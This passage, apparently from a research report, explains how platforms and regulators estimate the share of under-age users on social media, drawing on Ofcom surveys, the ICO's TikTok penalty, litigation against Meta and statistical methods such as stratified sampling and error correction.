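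Other errors make the declared counts too high. A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 adds to the 13-to-15 band, as does a teenager's second account. YouTube's 95% is therefore weak evidence that its users are honest, because errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Overcounting can be large. Instagram's 16-to-17 band contains 738,000 monthly users, but only about 640,000 Australians are that age if the year groups are equal. The rest must be second accounts or people of other ages.

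### How a false age grows older

A false birth date stays in the record, so the declared age remains wrong by the same number of years as the user gets older. Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022), an announcement by the UK's communications regulator, gives the example of Adam, who is 8 and signs up as a 13-year-old. When he is 13, his profile will give his age as 18, and the platform may show him adult content.

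The gap between the declared and the real age stays constant unless someone changes the declared birth date. If a child signs up at age s and claims to be 13, the gap is 13 − s years, and the declared age reaches 18 when the child is s + 5.

| Real age at sign-up, claiming to be 13 | Real age when the account reaches 16 | Real age when the account reaches 18 | Years as a declared adult before turning 18 |
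|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 | 13 | 15 | 3 |
| 12 | 15 | 17 | 1 |

A child can become a declared adult without ever having claimed to be one. A 10-year-old who has just signed up as 13 will be wrongly recorded as an adult from age 15 until turning 18. The records would therefore stay wrong for years even if every new user gave their true birth date from tomorrow.

A rate of false adult ages from a long-established platform could also be too high for a new one. On a service that opened two years ago, users who declared an age of 13 when they signed up are listed as 15 at most, so every minor who appears as an adult must have claimed to be at least 16 or changed the date later.

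### Measuring false ages

Ofcom tried to measure how many children have a false adult age on their profiles. It commissioned a pilot survey in 2022 and four more waves between August 2023 and February 2025. It calls the declared age on a child's profile the "user age".

For the four waves, the polling company YouGov recruited children aged 8 to 17 through parents on its panel. Each child gave their real date of birth. They then said, for each platform, how long they had had their own profile, which date of birth they had used to set it up, and whether they had changed it since. Ofcom's *Children's Online User Ages Wave 4 Quantitative Research Study Technical Report* gives the rules for turning these answers into a present user age:

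- If the child entered a false age and never changed it, Ofcom adds the years since sign-up to that age.
- If the child claims to have entered their real date but is still under 13, Ofcom assumes that the profile started at 13 and adds the years since.
- If the child can't remember, Ofcom works out how old they were at sign-up. It assumes a starting age of 13 if they were younger than that, and their real age otherwise.
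- If the child has changed the date, Ofcom uses the new age, or 13 if the new age is lower.

A 14-year-old who has had a profile for three years joined at 11, when the platform would have rejected their real birth date. If the child can't remember the date they gave, Ofcom assumes they declared an age of 13, so their user age is now 16.

Ofcom calls its results minimum estimates because the calculation is complex, and several of its rules do tend to produce low figures. When a child can't remember what birth date they entered, Ofcom assumes the lowest age that the platform would have accepted, even though the child might have claimed to be 18. This rule affected 20% of the children in the third wave's calculation and 27% in the fourth's. If a 14-year-old who joined at 11 says they entered their real birth date, Ofcom accepts the answer, although the platform would have turned that child away.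 Some children may also not admit to giving a false date, as in any survey about breaking rules.

But other choices raise the estimate. If a child's profiles have different user ages, Ofcom uses the oldest. This affected 26% of the children in the third wave. Using the oldest age makes sense for Ofcom's purpose, since one adult profile is enough to expose a child to adult content, but an operator needs the rate on its own service, which will usually be lower. Ofcom also dropped the few cases in which the user age was below the real age. So Ofcom's figure can reasonably be called a minimum for the proportion of children with at least one adult profile, but not for the proportion on any single platform.

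### No clear fall since 2022

In the 2022 pilot, 32% of 8- to 17-year-olds with a profile had a user age of 18 or over. Ofcom's *Children's User Age Wave 3* (2024) puts the figure at 22% in August 2024, but Ofcom warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The pilot did not allow for children who had changed their date of birth after signing up, so it may have overstated the share. Some children in the pilot may also have been thinking of YouTube Kids.

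The later waves are comparable with one another and show no fall. The figure was 22% in August 2023, 21% in January 2024 and 22% in August 2024. A simple random sample the size of the third wave's would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

In the third wave, 17% of 8- to 12-year-olds with a profile had an adult user age, as did 26% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 28% of 16- to 17-year-olds. False ages that increase each year after sign-up would produce this rise. But the rise isn't independent evidence of that process, because Ofcom assumes it when adding the years since sign-up to the age given then.

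Declared ages can also change for other reasons. In the third wave, 28% of 8- to 17-year-olds with a TikTok profile said they had changed the date of birth on it since setting it up, as did 23% on Snapchat and 14% on YouTube. Some may have corrected a false date, perhaps after the platform questioned it. Ofcom suspects that others misunderstood the question and meant that the platform had rejected their real date of birth at sign-up.

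For the fourth wave, YouGov surveyed 1,793 children in January and February 2025, and the user-age calculation included 1,544 of them. Ofcom's *Notification of proposed changes to the Children's Online User Ages research* (2025), published that May, cited "minimal changes in trends" from one half-year to the next and proposed running the survey once a year instead of twice. The proportion with an adult profile therefore probably stayed close to 22%.

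### Correcting the declared share

With a rate of false adult ages, an operator can correct the declared share. Let D be the share of accounts that declare an age under 18, and m the proportion of minors who declare 18 or over. If no adults claim to be minors, the declared minors are the fraction 1 − m of all minors, so

true share = D ÷ (1 − m)

Instagram's declared share of minors in Australia was 5.6%. If 22% of minors claim to be adults, which is Ofcom's figure, the corrected share is 5.6 ÷ 0.78, or about 7.2%. The same correction raises Snapchat's share from 12.4% to 15.9%. If half of all minors claimed to be adults, Instagram's share would be 11.2%.

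These figures are only illustrative, because they combine Australian accounts with British children. The 22% counts children with an adult age on at least one platform. For Instagram alone, the rate in the third wave was 19%, which gives a corrected share of 6.9%. Across the nine platforms with enough answers, the rate ranged from 10% on Pinterest to 21% on Facebook and X. These rates still describe children with profiles, while the Australian figures describe accounts active in a given month.

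The assumption about adults matters more. If a proportion a of adults declare an age under 18, the formula becomes

true share = (D − a) ÷ (1 − m − a)

Because adults greatly outnumber minors on Instagram, even a low value of a has a large effect on the estimate. If 1% of adults declared an age under 18, the corrected share of minors would be 6.0% instead of 7.2%. At 1.3%, the two kinds of false age would cancel out, and the declared share of 5.6% would be correct. Ofcom surveyed only children, so its data can't provide a value for a.

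The correction also depends on the age limit. For Australia's limit of 16, m is the proportion of under-16s who declare 16 or over, which was 36% across all platforms in the third wave. This limit allows a test of the method, because the Australian survey covered ages 8 to 15. In the table below, the corrected shares use Ofcom's rate for each platform, and the last column is the survey's estimate of account holders divided by the service's monthly users.

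| Service | Declared share under 16 | British under-16s declaring 16 or over | Corrected share under 16 | Share aged 8 to 15, from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 3.3% | 26% | 4.4% | 11.2% |
| Snapchat | 5.3% | 27% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| TikTok | 2.1% | 33% | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Instagram | 1.8% | 33% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Facebook | 0.8% | 34% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| YouTube | 1.3% | 32% | 1.9% | 2.2% |

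The correction brings Instagram and YouTube close to the survey's figures and closes about half of Snapchat's gap. TikTok, Discord and Facebook remain at half the survey's figure or less. False ages alone would explain TikTok's gap only if about 71% of its account holders aged 8 to 15 declared an age of 16 or over, which is more than twice the British rate. Many of those accounts may be inactive in a typical month. If so, the survey's share is too high as a prior for monthly users, and the right figure for TikTok is between 3.1% and 7.2%.

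The correction fails at a limit of 13 on a service that rejects younger users at sign-up. Every under-13 with an ordinary account has declared an age of 13 or over, so the declared share is zero, m is 100%, and the formula divides zero by zero. Declared ages then contain no information about how many under-13s the service has, and an operator who needs that prior has to get it from another source.

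### The prior among declared adults

A service may have no need to estimate the ages of users who already admit to being minors. YouTube, for example, always blocks declared 13- to 17-year-olds from age-restricted videos. It runs its age-inference model on users who declare 18 or over and try to watch one. The right prior for such a check is the share of minors among declared adults:

share among declared adults = (true share − D) ÷ (1 − D)

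With Instagram's figures and Ofcom's 22%, this is (7.2% − 5.6%) ÷ 94.4%, or about 1.7%. An operator who used 7.2% would overstate the prior more than fourfold. At a prior of 1.7%, a flag from the first section's invented check, which has a likelihood ratio of 16, would be right only about 21% of the time.

Even that may be too optimistic, because the likelihood ratio could be lower in this group. In Ofcom's third wave, 16- and 17-year-olds with a profile were more likely than 8- to 12-year-olds to have an adult user age, so the minors among declared adults are probably older than minors in general and harder to tell from adults.

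Newer figures for m may be hard to find. Ofcom had planned a fifth wave for early 2026 but cancelled it, according to *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, its notice on the UK government's website. Ofcom says the method is "no longer feasible" because of the changing online landscape and its new codes for protecting children.

Those codes have led more services to check ages. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*, Ofcom found that 51% of 8- to 17-year-olds who use popular services had been asked to prove their age, up from 41% before the new duties took effect. A service that has scanned a child's face may replace the declared age with its own estimate, which the child may never see. Adding the years since sign-up to the age first entered would then no longer give the age the service has on record. The 22% dates from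 before this change, so an operator who applied it to British accounts in 2026 could be correcting for false ages the service has already found.

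## Company estimates disclosed to regulators and courts

Declared birth dates can't show how many under-13s use a service that rejects them at sign-up. The company often has better evidence, such as moderators' reviews of accounts, its own market research and reports from other users. Companies rarely publish this evidence, and much of what is public came out because a regulator demanded it or a government sued.

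### Legal tests that depend on the share

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires search services and services where users share content to carry out a children's access assessment (a child is anyone under 18). The provider first asks whether children can access the service. According to Ofcom's *Children's access assessments guidance*, it may answer no only if it uses age checks that normally keep children out. Otherwise it must consider the "child user condition", which a service meets if a significant number of its users are children or if it is the kind of service likely to attract a significant number of children.

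The Act doesn't put a figure on "significant", but the term includes a number that is significant in proportion to the service's UK users. A large number could therefore also count even if it is a small share of users. Facebook's declared share of minors in Australia was only 2.3%, for example, but that was 455,000 people, and a British service with as many would struggle to call them insignificant. Ofcom's *Draft children's access assessments guidance* tells providers to look at evidence of who actually uses the service rather than who is meant to.

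The assessment produces few estimates of the share because it requires only a yes or no answer. A provider that accepts that the children's duties apply to it can answer yes without counting anyone. Most providers will probably have to answer yes, since Ofcom expects in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that children are likely to access most services that lack highly effective age checks.

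The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses a similar test to decide which services its children's code covers. In its guidance, the ICO counts any more-than-trivial number of children as significant, and it sets no percentage either.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a service to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13 if the service is directed to children, or if the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the Federal Trade Commission considers reliable evidence about the composition of the audience, along with the subject matter, visual style and advertising. There is no set percentage. When Virginia joined a lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the state's attorney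 general argued that millions of daily users under 13 showed that Instagram was to some extent directed at children, according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023).

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can ask a service how many children and adults use it, and gave eight services 30 days to answer. Their answers included the counts by declared age in the previous section and some research by TikTok and Twitch. There is no threshold, because companies are only expected to report their numbers.

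### TikTok's under-age accounts in the UK

In April 2023, the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million for breaches of data protection law between May 2018 and July 2020, including using under-13s' data without parental consent. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* records that the regulator asked TikTok for its best estimate of how many account holders were under 13. TikTok replied that it could not provide one and had never made one.

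The ICO therefore made its own estimate, explained in *Estimated TikTok users in the UK, under the age of 13* (2023). It concluded that between 1.1 and 1.4 million under-13s had a TikTok account in 2020. TikTok had 17.7 million monthly users in the UK that July, so under-13s made up roughly 6% to 8% of them.

The table shows the main evidence, with each figure converted to a share of users or accounts. The last column applies the hypothetical check from the first section, which has a likelihood ratio of 16.

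| Evidence | Share under 13 | Chance that a flagged user is under 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts TikTok deleted as under-age, December 2018 to July 2020 | 0.9% | 12% |
| Survey of parents, November 2020 to January 2021 | 8.1% | 59% |
| TikTok's samples of accounts with a recently viewed profile or video, August to October 2021 | 7.1% | 55% |
| TikTok's samples of accounts with a recently viewed video, October to December 2021 | 14.1% | 72% |

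The deletion figure, 152,978 accounts, is far too low to use as a prior. It counts only the accounts moderators found, and TikTok acknowledged in its own documents that it was not banning some under-13s. Deletions also depend on how hard a company looks. Worldwide, TikTok removed 0.9 million suspected under-13 accounts in the third quarter of 2020 and 20.6 million in the second quarter of 2022. Its user base can't have grown nearly that fast.

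The survey figure comes from Ofcom, which asked parents whether their child used TikTok to post or share videos. Posting requires an account, so the ICO treated a yes as a sign that the child had one. It multiplied the rate at each age from 3 to 12 by the number of children of that age who went online, which gave 1.44 million account holders. About 27% of these were aged 3 to 7. That is hard to believe, because a parent who says a five-year-old shares TikTok videos may well mean on the parent's account. Leaving out these ages would reduce the total to about 1.06 million. TikTok raised the problem of parents' accounts, but the ICO called this highly speculative and pointed out that the survey would also miss children who had an account but never posted.

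The most informative evidence came from TikTok's trust and safety team, which began sampling UK accounts in August 2021 and calculating the percentage it labelled as under-age, known internally as a "badness score". The average rose from 7.1% to 14.1% when the team excluded accounts that had only had their profile viewed and sampled only those with a recently viewed video. The ICO suggested that reviewers may find it easier to recognise a child from videos than from a profile. Under-13s may also post more than older users, in which case 14.1% could be a reasonable prior for a system that checks people who post but much too high for one that checks everybody.

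These percentages are still the proportion of accounts that reviewers labelled, which may differ from the proportion that belonged to under-13s. TikTok had also described "badness" as covering several kinds of possible rule-breaking, and the ICO noted that TikTok hadn't explained what else the under-age score might include.

The ICO's final range of 1.1 to 1.4 million is the overlap between two ranges, not a margin of error. Deletions and the survey gave 150,000 to 1.4 million, and TikTok's samples gave 1.1 to 2.7 million. TikTok objected that its samples were small, unrepresentative and a year too late, and that some people have several accounts. These objections are fair, but TikTok did not claim that the estimate was too high or offer an alternative, and the ICO kept its range.

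The penalty notice also contains a figure that avoids the usual problem with declared ages. Until June 2017, people could sign up without indicating their age. When TikTok later asked these users for a date of birth, about 5% gave one that made them younger than 13. Children who falsely claimed to be older would not have been counted, so the true share in this group was probably higher. These were early users, though, and may not resemble the people who joined later.

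### Meta's estimate for Instagram

In October 2023, 33 American states sued Meta in federal court, partly for collecting data from under-13s in breach of COPPA. Most of the relevant passages were redacted at first. When they became public, Courthouse News reported that the complaint cited an internal Meta document from 2018 estimating that 4 million Americans under 13 had used Instagram in 2015, or about 30% of all 10- to 12-year-olds in the country.

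The 30% is a share of children, not of users. If Instagram had 80 million American users at the time (an illustrative figure), the 4 million would be 5% of them.

Other figures from the lawsuit are even harder to use:

- A chart of Instagram's monthly reach showed that it had between 20% and 60% of 11- to 13-year-olds, according to the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *Meta Secretly 'Coveted and Pursued' Preteens Not Supposed to be on Instagram*. This group includes 13-year-olds, who are allowed to have an account, and the quoted passage doesn't explain why the range is so wide.
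- Meta received more than 1.1 million reports about under-age users between early 2019 and mid-2023, according to Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’ to keep underage users*. Several reports may concern the same account, some may be mistaken, and nobody reports most accounts.
- Virginia's attorney general said Meta knew that over 50% of users under 13 lied about their age at sign-up. Since an under-13 can pass Meta's age gate only by lying, the 50% must describe some other group, perhaps one that includes children whom the gate turned away or accounts that predate it.

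The 4 million figure could be better than any outside estimate, because Meta can see how people behave on Instagram, whom they follow and what other users report about them. But it could equally have come from a survey and have the usual problems of surveys. The states didn't need to explain the method, because they were trying to show that Meta knew about the children. They also chose which documents to quote and had reason to prefer large numbers. The estimate was eight years old when it became public.

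Meta responded that the complaint misrepresented its work to make the online experience safe for teenagers, according to Udayavani, an Indian news site. The trial might have revealed how Meta arrived at its numbers, but the two sides settled on 26 August 2026, before the fifth day. Meta will pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, or up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, according to *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. Meta did not admit the allegations.

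### Findings by the European Commission and Ofcom

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services create. On 29 April 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken this law by failing to keep under-13s off Instagram and Facebook. The Commission called Meta's risk assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" and contrasted it with evidence from across the EU that roughly 10% to 12% of children under 13 use one or both services (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

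The Commission had examined Meta's internal data and documents, but it attributed this figure of 10% to 12% only to "large bodies of evidence" and gave no date or method. Like the 30% in the American lawsuit, it is a share of children rather than of users. The age range is unclear. If the figure covers every child from birth to 12, and all the users among them are aged 8 to 12, then between 26% and 31% of children aged 8 to 12 use the services. The Australian survey found 13% for Instagram and 12% for Facebook, so at most 25% used either one. If the Commission's evidence instead comes from surveys that start at age 9, as some European surveys do, the same 10% to 12% would represent only about a third as many children.

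Meta disagreed with the finding and said it had measures to detect and remove under-age accounts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta breaches EU law by failing to keep children off Facebook*. The finding is provisional, and Meta can examine the Commission's files and reply before any final decision. Meta could include its own estimate in the reply, although nothing obliges it to publish one.

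Ofcom has made a more direct comparison for under-18s. It asked four social media services that use age inference how many users they were applying child protections to, and compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Ofcom reported in July 2026 that the companies' figures did not consistently match its estimates and were in some cases consistently lower. This may be partly because Ofcom included people who were not logged in, while the companies mostly counted accounts. But Ofcom also thought some services may have failed to detect a large proportion of their child users.

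Ofcom published neither set of numbers and did not name the services in its comparison, so outsiders can't derive a prior from its finding. Even if the companies' numbers became public, they would only count users whom a service treats as children, leaving out every child the model missed and including every adult it flagged by mistake. An operator who used such a count as the prior for the same model would feed the model's errors back into it.

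### Whether liability discourages measurement

A company that estimates how many under-13s use its service may be creating evidence against itself, since a company without such records is harder to accuse. The states used Meta's research as evidence against it. MediaPost's *Meta 'Frequently' Collected Data From Known Children, States Allege* reported their allegation that Meta kept "extensive internal records documenting its actual knowledge" of under-13s on Instagram.

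Some evidence suggests that companies respond to this incentive. According to Maryland Matters, the complaint refers to discussions in which Meta's researchers took pains to avoid uncovering under-13s in their studies. This may be the accusers' interpretation of an ordinary precaution, because researchers would need parents' consent to knowingly study under-13s. TikTok's claim that it had never made an estimate is harder to explain innocently. Its internal documents said that "a significant percentage of our users are underage", so someone at the company had at least a rough idea.

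However, an estimate of the share may not count as actual knowledge in law, because knowing that 5% of accounts belong to under-13s doesn't tell a company which accounts they are. The states' case did not settle the question, because the consent judgment sets no precedent outside the states that joined it. Companies also have commercial reasons to measure the share. If the states' account of the charts is right, Meta was tracking, despite the legal risk, how many 11- and 12-year-olds Instagram reached.

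Not having an estimate did not protect TikTok either. The ICO said its own approach was reasonable partly because TikTok had refused to provide an estimate, and TikTok criticised the ICO's number but could not offer an alternative. In the EU, a poor assessment of the risk to under-13s can itself be part of the breach. European law therefore gives companies more reason to measure how many of their users are under 13 than COPPA's actual-knowledge test does.

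The deterrent is probably real in the United States, but it may discourage companies from recording or sharing estimates more than from making them. Two companies are too few to be sure, and both cases concern the minimum age of 13, where any younger user with an ordinary account is breaking the rules. A service that openly allows teenagers has less to fear from counting its users under 18.

The American settlement should produce more evidence. Within a year of its effective date, Meta must set up a system to assess whether users are under 13. It must also develop and test a model to identify them, remove the accounts it finds, and report on enforcement every year. Hunton notes that an independent auditor will publish summaries. If the annual reports give only the number of accounts removed, they will have the same weakness as TikTok's deletion counts. To estimate the share, outsiders would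 also need to know how many under-13s the model misses and how many older users it flags by mistake.

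## Checking the ages of a sample of accounts

An operator can estimate the share of minors by drawing accounts at random, establishing each holder's age by a better method than its usual one, and applying the result to the whole service. If 75 of 3,000 sampled accounts belong to minors, the estimated share is 2.5%. Unlike most surveys, such an audit counts minors and adults in the same units. It also includes minors whom the service's own systems have missed, unlike a count of removed accounts. The main difficulty is establishing the account holders' ages.

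### How many accounts, and which

The operator should draw the sample from the accounts that its age-inference system will assess. If the system examines only users who declare an age of 18 or over, the sample should include only those users.

The rarer minors are, the more accounts the audit needs. For a margin of error equal to a fifth of the share itself (at the usual 95% confidence level), the number is about

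n = 96 × (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the share of minors.

| Share of minors | Margin of error | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 points | 140 |
| 12% | 2.4 points | 700 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 points | 3,700 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 points | 19,100 |

An audit of 1,000 accounts that finds no minors at all still leaves room for a share of up to about 0.3%.

A large service can afford this many checks. Ofcom estimated that the services it studied in 2025 paid outside companies a median of about £0.06 per age check, and none paid more than £0.30. At £0.30 each, 19,100 checks would cost less than £6,000, plus staff time.

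Finding a suitable check is harder, especially at the lower age limits. According to the law firm TLT's summary, *Determining User Age* (2026), Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) accepts four methods for telling whether someone has reached 16: matching a photo to an identity document, digital identity services, checks through a bank, and facial age estimation. There are fewer options than at 18, and some 16- and 17-year-olds would first have to get a photo ID. At 13, auditors might have to ask parents. TikTok already lets 13- to 17-year-olds appeal a ban by having a parent confirm their age, but a parent who helped a 10-year-old open the account may also confirm the false birth date.

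### Taking more accounts from the high scores

A simple random sample spends most of its checks on obvious adults. If the service already has an age-inference model, it can sort accounts by score, check a larger proportion of those with high scores, and then weight each group by its true size. This is called stratified sampling. Here is an invented example with 3,000 checks:

| Model's score | Proportion of all accounts | Accounts checked | Minors found | Share of minors in the group |
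|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1,950 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Middle | 8% | 750 | 75 | 10% |
| High | 2% | 300 | 180 | 60% |

share of minors = (0.90 × 10/1,950) + (0.08 × 75/750) + (0.02 × 180/300) = 2.5%

The weights are essential. Minors hold 265 of the 3,000 accounts checked, or 8.8%, and reporting that unweighted figure would overstate the share of minors on the service more than threefold.

The margin of error is about 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.55 for a simple random sample of 3,000 accounts. A simple random sample would need about 7,600 accounts to match it. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, because the share of minors in each group comes from the age checks rather than the model's scores. A poor model only makes the gain in precision smaller.

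However, an operator can check too many accounts with high scores and too few with low scores. If it checked 2,000 accounts with high scores, 700 in the middle and only 300 with low scores, the margin would grow to about 0.74 points, wider than if it had not used the scores at all. Nearly a fifth of the minors in this example have low scores, and the operator could expect to find only one or two of them in 300 checks.

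### Holders who refuse or give up

A minor who expects to lose their account has good reason not to complete an age check. Suppose that 12% of users are minors, and that 80% of the adults in the sample complete the check but only 30% of the minors do. Minors would then make up 4.9% of the completed checks, less than half their true share. A larger sample would not help, because minors would still be less likely than adults to complete the check.

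The operator can at least work out how wrong the result could be. In this example, 26% of the sample doesn't complete the check, and confirmed minors are 3.6% of everyone sampled. The share of minors in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 3.6%, if all the missing holders are adults, to 29.6%, if they are all minors. A range this wide is of little use as a prior, so the completion rate matters as much as the number of accounts sampled.

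Adults also avoid age checks. Ofcom reports that traffic to many pornography sites fell sharply after they introduced checks, while some sites without checks gained users. An operator therefore can't assume that everyone who abandons a check is a minor. According to the eSafety Commissioner, Meta deletes accounts it suspects belong to under-13s if the holder doesn't supply adequate documents in time. This may be a reasonable way to enforce an age limit, but the deleted accounts will include some held by people aged 13 or over who had no documents or ignored the request.

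One remedy is to choose a random subset of the people who didn't respond and try much harder to reach them, perhaps by offering a choice of methods or a payment. If the operator chose 200 people and nearly all of them responded, it could apply their share of minors to the rest of the people who hadn't responded. Another remedy is to promise that the result will not affect the account. In the United States that promise would be hard to keep for under-13s, because confirming a particular child's age would probably count as actual knowledge under COPPA. An independent auditor who passed on only the totals might avoid the problem, but that legal question seems to be unsettled.

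The results of age checks that services already carry out can give a biased estimate of the share of minors among their users. Ofcom counted over 69 million checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, but five of the social media services it studied require a check only from users who try to open restricted content or features. Those users are not a random sample, and the minors among them can give up the attempt instead of completing the check.

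### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Human reviewers can look at an account without the holder's cooperation, which removes the problem of refusals. They will make mistakes instead. If s is the true share of minors, the proportion of accounts that reviewers flag is

flagged share = (s × sensitivity) + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the minors they catch and the second counts the adults they flag by mistake. Solving for s gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

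share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers flag 8% of accounts and catch 80% of minors. The answer then depends heavily on their specificity:

| Specificity | Adults flagged by mistake | Corrected share of minors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 99% | 1% | 8.9% |
| 97% | 3% | 6.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 92% | 8% | 0% |

At 92% specificity, reviewers would flag 8% of accounts even if the service had no minors. If the assumed specificity is below 92%, the formula gives a negative share, so either that assumption is too low or the sample contained unusually few flags by chance. Errors in sensitivity affect the estimate less. With specificity at 97%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the corrected share from 6.5% to 8.8%.

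In 2021, TikTok's staff reviewed samples of British accounts and labelled 7.1% of one sample and 14.1% of a later one as under-age. If the reviewers had 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the correction lowers these shares to 2.8% and 12.1%. The first share falls more because accounts wrongly labelled under-age make up more of it.

Operators have to estimate their reviewers' error rates by testing the reviewers on people of known age, which adds uncertainty. In the 6.5% example, an audit of 3,000 accounts would have a margin of error of 1.3 points if the error rates were known exactly. If the rates came from a trial with 500 known adults and 200 known minors, the margin would be about 2.3 points, mostly because of uncertainty in the error rate measured on the 500 adults. The people in the trial should also be similar in age to the service's users.

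False alarms matter most in the low-score group of a stratified sample, where each flag represents hundreds of accounts even on a fairly small service. In the example above, reviewers with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 19 of the adults with low scores, nearly twice the number of minors in that group. After weighting, those mistakes would add 0.9 points to a true share of 2.5%. The operator could avoid most of this error by requesting proof of age from everyone the reviewers flag, although some would refuse.

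Reviewers who normally enforce the rules may need new instructions before they measure ages. Meta told the eSafety Commissioner that reviewers who are unsure whether a user is under 13 must treat the user as under-age and require identification. That rule makes sense for protecting children, but it lowers specificity. Reviewers may also defer to the software that sends them cases. In the first seven months of 2024, TikTok's moderators reviewed about 323,000 automated and user reports of under-13s, and the company banned about 303,000 accounts, equal to 94% of the number of reports. The models may be very precise, or the moderators may rarely overrule them. An audit should therefore hide the model's score from reviewers and mix suspicious accounts with ordinary ones.

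### TikTok's and Twitch's research

The eSafety Commissioner asked eight services whether they had done any research between January and July 2024 to estimate how many of their users were under 13. Discord, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat and YouTube had done none. TikTok and Twitch had, but neither study produced a public estimate.

TikTok's teams looked for under-age accounts that its models had not initially identified. The company calls the rate at which such accounts get past the models the "pass-through rate". It also tracks the models' recall, which is another name for sensitivity. With a reliable figure for recall, the calculation would be short:

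under-13 accounts = accounts correctly detected ÷ recall

TikTok removed about 90,000 Australian accounts as suspected under-13s in the third quarter of 2024. If all the removals were correct, the service had about 100,000 under-13 accounts during the quarter at 90% recall, or about 300,000 at 30% recall. TikTok said it could not provide an estimated total, and the regulator's description of the research gives no figure for recall, the pass-through rate or the number of accounts TikTok examined.

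Even a published rate might not have been suitable for estimating the share of minors. TikTok described the research as targeted, and its purpose was to improve the models. Analysts can learn a lot about mistakes by looking where they are likely, as when TikTok's data scientists noticed that users were wearing masks to evade detection. But a targeted search can't show how common missed accounts are across the service. To estimate that, TikTok would have to review a random sample of the accounts its models had cleared.

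Twitch, a livestreaming service, came closer to a proper audit. Its reviewers watched samples of livestreams and judged whether each streamer was under 13. Twitch used these judgments to estimate the percentage of streams worldwide with a streamer under 13. The eSafety Commissioner's report omits that percentage, how Twitch chose the streams, how many it sampled and how often the reviewers were wrong.

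Live video lets reviewers see and hear the streamer, so they may judge age better than people who see only a profile. However, a sample of streams favours frequent streamers. Someone who streams every day is 30 times as likely to appear in it as someone who streams once a month. Twitch could correct for this by giving each sampled stream a weight of one divided by the number of streams that person made in the period. The result would be the share of under-13s among streamers, not among all users, most of whom only watch and so can't be sampled this way.

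### Why removals don't measure the share

TikTok removed 24,304,797 accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2024 because it suspected that the holders were under 13. Such a count is not an estimate of how many under-13s use a service, as the eight services' answers for January to July 2024 show. Those answers are evidently for Australia, given the size of TikTok's worldwide total. The table compares the number of accounts that six services suspended for being under 13 with the number of account holders aged 8 to 12 estimated earlier from the regulator's survey.

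| Service | Accounts suspended as under 13 | Estimated account holders aged 8 to 12 | Suspensions as a proportion of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 303,031 | 183,000 | 166% |
| Instagram | 9,610 | 106,000 | 9% |
| Facebook | 9,369 | 103,000 | 9% |
| YouTube (three months only) | 15,500 | 206,000 | 8% |
| Discord | 6,109 | 100,000 | 6% |
| Snapchat | 32 | 203,000 | 0.02% |

Snapchat probably had more under-13 account holders than TikTok but suspended about one account for every 9,500 that TikTok did. The difference reflects how the companies looked for under-13s. TikTok used models designed to find them, and 94% of its suspensions came from its own detection. Snapchat only began testing such a tool in June 2024, and in 2022 it had withdrawn its dedicated option for reporting under-age users because too many reports gave it nothing to act on. Discord's and Meta's age models could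 not identify under-13s because their lowest age group started at 13.

TikTok's figure has the opposite problem, as it exceeds the estimated number of children with an account. Some children may have opened several accounts, some of the people suspended were probably 13 or older, and the survey may have missed many children. In the survey, 10% of the account holders aged 8 to 12 said a service had closed one of their accounts that year because they were too young. That is about 46,000 children, far fewer than the number of accounts TikTok alone suspended. Only children who still had an account were asked this question, so it missed any who had lost their only one.

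A further problem is that removals accumulate over time, while the share describes the users present at one moment. If the rates of joining and removal are steady, then

under-age accounts present = removals per month × average months before removal

TikTok suspended about 43,000 accounts a month. If it found each one within a week, about 10,000 of them would have been on the service at any time, or 0.1% of its 9.7 million monthly users in Australia. If it took six months, there would have been about 260,000, or 2.7%. The number of removals alone therefore can't establish how many under-13s were using the service. Both estimates also leave out the accounts that TikTok never found.

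Very low counts of minors may be unreliable, as data on dating apps suggest. At the four dating services that Ofcom studied, fewer than 0.04% of the users who completed an age check between July and November 2025 were later identified as under 18. Ofcom points out that this could mean either that the checks work or that the services rarely detect the minors who pass them. In December, 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most widely used dating apps, the same proportion as before the new child-safety duties began in July. These visitors spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, so some of them probably got past the check. The 12% comes from only 118 teenagers and has a margin of error of about six points, but it is hard to reconcile with apps that have almost no minors.

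### Comparing two lists

Removal records could become more useful if a service kept two separate lists of suspected minors. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count people who are hard to survey, such as drug users. The basic formula is

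total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

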